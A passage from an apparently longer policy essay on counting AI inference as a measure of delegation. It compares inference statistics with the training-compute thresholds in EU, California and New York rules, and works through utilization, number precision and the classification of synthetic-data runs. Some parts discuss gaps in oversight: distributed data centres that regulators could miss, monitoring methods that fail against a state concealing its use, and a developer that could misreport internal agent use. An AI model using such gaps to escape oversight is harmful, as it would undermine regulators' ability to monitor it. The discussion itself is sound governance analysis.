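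When someone runs an open-weight model on private hardware, no sale takes place, so neither the developer nor a tax office has a record of it. Irwin and colleagues regard these models as a core weakness of their scheme and suggest tracking the hardware instead. Private use is one of several possible explanations for the gap between the annual total and the daily series in China's 2025 figures. If it explains the whole gap, a count that relies on the large model companies would miss nearly a third of the total.

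Phones probably matter less. If a billion phones each processed 10,000 tokens a day with a 3-billion-parameter model, they would process 10 trillion tokens a day, about 2 percent of Exponential View's world figure. Their share of FLOP would be under 0.1 percent, assuming that models elsewhere typically have 100 billion parameters. A collector could leave phones out of a compute total for some years, though perhaps not out of a token total.

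Companies' internal use is harder to dismiss. OpenAI used about half its compute for research and development in 2025. If a tenth of that half went to staff using finished models, it would add 10 percent to the inference that OpenAI ran for customers, and sales figures would not include it.

Work bought from abroad distorts comparisons between countries. The United States hosts an estimated 50 to 60 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to *Photons = Tokens*, and serves mostly users elsewhere. If Americans accounted for a quarter of use and American data centers for 55 percent, counting by data center location would more than double the American share and cut the rest of the world's by 40 percent. Counting by the customer's billing address would correct this, but only for direct purchases. If an insurance office sent its claims to an outsourcing firm in Manila that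 used AI agents, the tokens would be counted in the Philippines even though the policyholders live elsewhere.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Nobody needs to read prompts to compile a national total. The risk to privacy grows when collectors also ask which tasks people delegate and whether anyone reviews the results, but those details make the total worth having. Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs, and that the law on it is less developed than the technology. For compute records, Heim and colleagues sensibly suggest that governments receive aggregated, anonymous figures and that providers share the details only if an investigation calls for them.

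Companies also object because rivals could learn a lot from a developer's token volume about its revenue, its spare capacity and the success of its latest product. Publishing only the national total may not prevent this. If two companies supply nearly all of a country's AI, and one of them processes 6 trillion tokens of a published total of 10 trillion, it can work out that the other processes about 4 trillion. Statistical offices usually withhold figures that reveal a company's data in this way. With so few large developers, they might have to withhold most of the statistics, especially if they broke them down by industry. Publishing the figures a year late, or in broad ranges, would help.

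Whoever holds the unpublished data also becomes a target for foreign spies and rival companies, because the data would show how much compute each company uses and for what. An official who moved to a job in the industry would take some of that knowledge along.

These reasons justify limiting the data collected, but only weakly support collecting none. Google and several other companies already announce their token volumes when the figures make them look good, so secrecy can't be essential to their business. A yearly total for each country, divided into new input, cached input, output and reasoning tokens, would reveal less than some of those announcements. The case for secrecy is even weaker when the user is a public agency making decisions about citizens.

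### What governments ask for now

China's daily series is still the only one of its kind. Ansari reviewed the main rules on computing power in the EU, Britain and the United States, including the revoked American order, and found that none imposes obligations on inference.

The American government collects information about AI mostly by asking people. *What AI’s workplace adoption means for government agencies* (Breeden, 2026) describes Census data on how workers use AI in their jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics plans to add AI questions to its time-use survey for two years from January 2027, if the White House budget office approves. According to FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch*, the survey would be the first federal one to connect AI use with a full record of a person's day.

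Such a survey could show whether people who use AI spend fewer hours on a task, which a token count cannot show. It would provide little information about volume, because somebody who asks a chatbot two questions and somebody who leaves 20 agents running overnight might both report using AI at work that day.

The US government publishes an inventory of its own AI use. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports about 3,600 use cases. A translation tool and a system that screens benefit claims would each count as one. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, roughly a quarter of the government's total increase. NASA said that its strategy and actual use hadn't changed much, but that it had started to report more fully, partly by including research projects. An inference total could jump in the same way whenever the reporting rules changed.

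The inventory leaves out the Department of Defense and parts of the intelligence community. An official token count would probably leave them out too, and outsiders could do little to fill the gap. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference and found none adequate against a highly capable state that wanted to conceal what it was running.

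## How does counting inference differ from reporting training compute?

Governments that ask for compute figures have mostly asked how much was used to train particular models. An inference count would cover all kinds of models and would have to continue for as long as people use them. Existing rules on training compute are therefore a limited guide to designing an inference statistic.

### What the training rules require

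The EU's AI Act contains the most explicit duty to report training compute. *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks it poses to society, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission can impose the same duties on other models if it finds that their capabilities or impact are equivalent.

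The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross it, which can happen before training begins. The notice gives the compute in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵, and describes how the developer estimated it.

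The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) set its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer above the threshold must publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as its languages and intended uses, and must report critical safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates earn more than $500 million a year, it must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries, normally every three months, of its assessments of the risks from its own internal use. Training compute determines who has duties under the law, but none of these documents has to include a compute figure.

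New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), has the same threshold and similar duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments take effect in January 2027 and bring the law closer to California's. The original act also used compute to define a "large" developer. The legislature replaced that test with one based on annual revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

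Executive Order 14110, the revoked federal order of 2023, also set its threshold for reporting training runs at 10²⁶.

| Rule | Training threshold | Must developers report training compute? | Must they report inference volume? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | No |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | 10²⁶ operations | No | No |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶ operations | Yes, while in force | No |

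The state laws come closest to covering inference in their rules on internal use. Large developers must describe how they review risks before they deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", and a figure for internal inference would be an obvious way to do so. New York's law also creates an office that can consider further reporting requirements if these would help safety and transparency.

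That office probably could not ask for a statistic on delegation. Both states define a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Gradual disempowerment involves no such incident. The EU's definition of systemic risk is broader, since it covers effects on society as a whole and mentions a model's reach, which depends on how many people use it. But the presumption in Article 51 depends only on training compute.

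### What each figure describes

Suppose a developer trains the 100-billion-parameter model from the boiler example on 50 trillion tokens. For large language models of the standard kind, the European Commission gives the approximation

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

where *C* is the training compute, *P* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The result is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the EU threshold. The developer reports that figure whether it goes on to sell the model to half the companies in Europe or to none.

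A token takes about a third as much compute in inference as in training, so the model's inference compute will equal its training compute once it has processed 150 trillion tokens. At the volume Google reported in 2026, this would take about a day and a half. An office that used 10 million tokens a day would need 41,000 years.

A training total is also nearly complete when the developer reports it. It can still rise, because the EU treats later development by the same company as part of the same model, but only in steps that the company plans. Inference never reaches a final total, so a figure for it means little unless it covers a stated period. A statistician has to add up inference compute across many models, some of which used far less training compute than any threshold. The insurance office might process its claims with a small open-weight model that no regulator has reason to examine.

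Reporting training compute and tracking inference over time require different kinds of accuracy. The guidelines allow an error of 30 percent in a reported training figure. This matters only near the threshold, where a developer that estimates 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP might actually use 1.17 × 10²⁵ and have duties it doesn't know about. Inference figures tracked over time can tolerate a much larger error if it stays the same percentage of the total. A company that always missed a third of its inference would still report the correct growth rate.

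Crossing a training compute threshold also has an automatic consequence, whereas someone has to decide what a rise in an inference series means and how to respond. This makes the series easier to ignore, but it gives companies less reason to keep their totals just below a particular number.

### A day of inference and a training run

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was running about 10²⁵ FLOP of inference a day in autumn 2025. At that rate, its inference reached the EU's threshold for training compute in about one day and California's in about ten. Training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by outside estimates, equal to about 50 days of OpenAI's inference. By December OpenAI had about 870,000 H100-equivalents for inference, up from 480,000, so at the same efficiency it could have run that much inference in about 28 days.

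These comparisons indicate only scale. Fifty days of inference at OpenAI's estimated rate would process nearly a quadrillion tokens for customers without making any model more capable.

They are also rough, mainly because nobody outside OpenAI knows how hard its chips work. The European Commission gives a formula for estimating compute from hardware:

$$C = N \times L \times H \times U$$

*N* is the number of chips, *L* the time in seconds, *H* the operations a chip can perform per second at full speed, and *U* the fraction of full speed it reaches. If OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents each ran at 5 percent of 10¹⁵ operations per second, they would take nearly five days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP; at 30 percent, they would take about 19 hours. Matching the compute used to train Grok 4 would take them 40 to 240 days.

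Utilization also affects comparisons within a company. In the guidelines' worked examples for training, chips are assumed to reach 50 percent of full speed. If a developer splits its chips evenly between training at that speed and inference at only 10 percent, inference takes half of the chips' time but accounts for a sixth of the operations. A claim that "half our compute" goes to inference could refer to either share, so an official form would have to specify which one to report.

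Number precision complicates the calculation further, because an H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The EU counts all operations equally at any precision, and California and New York count both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer can't avoid a threshold by changing the number format.

Equal counting is reasonable for an inference statistic too, if *H* matches the precision the chips use. Suppose a company switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers and serves twice as many tokens with the same chips. An analyst who kept the old value of *H* would report no growth. Using 8-bit numbers and running at 30 percent of full speed, OpenAI's chips could have reached 10²⁵ FLOP in about ten hours.

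### Why use is harder to oversee

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that policymakers can govern AI through compute partly because large-scale use of compute is hard to hide. The paper applies this to deployment as well as training, since both often need thousands of specialized chips in data centers that draw a lot of power. A regulator should therefore be able to find the largest users of inference in much the same way as the largest developers.

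Inference compute can be harder to find than training compute. A large training run benefits greatly from having all its chips in one place, but the philosopher Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a company can easily spread inference over many locations. Twenty modest data centers could serve the same customers as one enormous site, and a regulator who looked only for enormous sites would miss them. Training also happens mostly before release, when a regulator can still ask for changes, while deployment can involve many copies of a model run by people the developer has never met.

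Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale compute out of governance, partly to protect privacy. This is sensible for controls on powerful models, though they acknowledge that some narrow models could be dangerous with little compute. The exclusion creates a larger gap in a measure of delegation, because thousands of small organizations could each hand important decisions to AI while staying below any reporting limit.

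Sampling is much more useful for estimating total inference than for finding dangerous models. A survey of 1 percent of small firms could give a fair estimate of how much inference they all run, but a regulator who inspected 1 percent of developers would probably miss the one with a dangerous model. An inference statistic could therefore combine full reports from the largest providers with a sample of everyone else.

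### More computation for each answer

So far, training compute has been used as an indicator of what a model can do, and inference compute as an indicator of how widely people use it. Ord's analysis weakens this distinction, because a model can often solve harder problems if it uses more inference compute on each one.

His first point is about how many copies of a model can run. After training a model, a developer can use the same chips to run many copies of it, "millions" according to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. If the model needs 100 times as much inference per task, the number of copies falls by a factor of 100. This is easiest to see if the extra inference consists of 100 simultaneous attempts. If the model instead reasons for longer, the chips can run as many tasks at once, but each takes 100 times as long. Either way, the chips finish 1 percent as many tasks in the same time.

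This change would not affect total inference compute if the chips stayed equally busy. The amount of work need not fall 100-fold, since the tasks might be harder and more valuable. But the same total could come from a country with a million AI systems doing routine office work or one with 10,000 working on difficult research.

Heavier inference could also delay the replacement of workers. Epoch AI priced the hour of debugging by GPT-5 at $1 to $10. If GPT-5 needed 100 times as much inference, the same work would cost $100 to $1,000, at least as much as hiring a software engineer to do it, and an employer would have no financial reason to switch. Ord suggests that the first systems to match human ability might cost more than the people they could replace, at least for a while.

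His second point concerns training thresholds. As a rule of thumb, he treats a tenfold increase in inference per task as equivalent to 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training compute:

$$\text{effective training compute} = C \times k^{0.7}$$

Here *C* is the actual training compute and *k* is the factor by which inference per task increases. If a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP and then uses 10,000 times as much inference per task, the result is about 6 × 10²⁶. The model's training compute is a tenth of the EU threshold, but on suitable tasks it could perform like a model trained with well over California's threshold.

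The rule has limits. Extra inference helps most where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and methods for using it often stop improving results after a certain point. Few customers could pay for 10,000 times the normal amount of inference on every task. But a regulator might still worry if someone could do so for a handful of important tasks.

Adding inference to the existing thresholds would not easily solve the problem. Ord explains that the thresholds are meant to separate models that could be dangerous from those that couldn't, and that whether a model crossed a threshold that included inference would depend on how it was used. The same model could be below the threshold when a student asks it for a recipe and above it when a laboratory runs it for a week on one problem. Ord considers a lower training threshold for models trained to use extra inference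 well, but notes that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

Publishing how inference is distributed across tasks, as well as the total, would help measure delegation. If half of a country's inference went into 0.1 percent of its tasks, a rise in the total might come from a few research projects while everyone else's use stayed the same.

### Inference that makes the next model

Developers can also use inference to change a model. One of Ord's examples is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. Given a position, its basic model suggested likely moves and estimated each player's chance of winning. A search program then called the model thousands of times to explore how the game might continue. With this extra inference, AlphaGo Zero chose better moves than the basic model could alone.

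DeepMind trained the model to predict the moves that the search had favored, so that it could find many of them without searching. The improved model then guided a new search, which found even better moves, and DeepMind repeated the process. After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. At the end of training, the model had a rating of 3,055 without search, about the level of a human professional, and 5,185 with search. Training had built into the model most of the ability that at first required inference during play, though search still added a great deal.

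Companies can try something similar with language models by having a model reason at length about a problem, keeping the best answers and training a new model on them. In February 2025, Ord was unsure how far this would go. He worried that a company could improve its models this way in private, because the EU's rules required oversight only at deployment. The later guidelines require earlier notification, but the duties still fall on companies that put their models on the EU market.

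The European Commission counts the computation used to generate training data as part of training if the data isn't publicly accessible. This includes the computation for output that the developer discards. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find those ten.

The amounts can be large. Suppose a 100-billion-parameter model generates 100 solutions for each of 10 million problems, at 10,000 tokens per solution, and the developer trains a model of the same size on the ten best solutions to each problem.

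| Step | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Writing all the solutions | 10 trillion | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| Training on the best tenth | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²³ |

More than three-quarters of the computation goes into writing the solutions. Epoch AI estimates that this step produces as many tokens as OpenAI processed in about half a day in autumn 2025. Nobody has delegated a task to the model, so counting those tokens as ordinary inference would make an intensive period of training look like a surge in delegation.

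Classifying each run by its purpose when it started would avoid this:

| Use of a model | Classification | Part of a delegation total? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a customer | Inference | Yes |
| Doing work for the developer's own staff | Inference | Yes, on a separate line |
| Testing a model before release | Inference | No, on a separate line |
| Writing training data, including discarded data | Training | No |
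| Writing trial answers for reinforcement learning | Training | No |

This mostly agrees with the EU's guidelines, except that they let developers leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, since such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. That exception is practical for a company that finds the data on the internet. But the company that generated the data knows why it ran the model, so it should report the run as training even if it later publishes the result.

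The EU also lets developers leave out evaluations, failed experiments that only informed the researchers, and the training of a larger model whose answers are used to train a smaller one. Subtracting the reported training compute from a company's total would wrongly count all of these as inference. Developers would have to report inference directly, preferably with a separate figure for the remaining research so that the parts add up to the total.

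Some inference runs also produce training data. If a customer asks for help with a contract and the developer later trains on the conversation, the compute used to answer the customer should still count as inference, because the customer delegated the work. The compute used for the later training counts separately. The same applies when an agent writes code for one of the developer's researchers and the record of its work becomes training data.

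A developer that wanted to report little internal delegation could claim that it ran all its internal coding agents to collect training data. An auditor could test this claim by sampling runs and checking whether anyone used the code the agents wrote.
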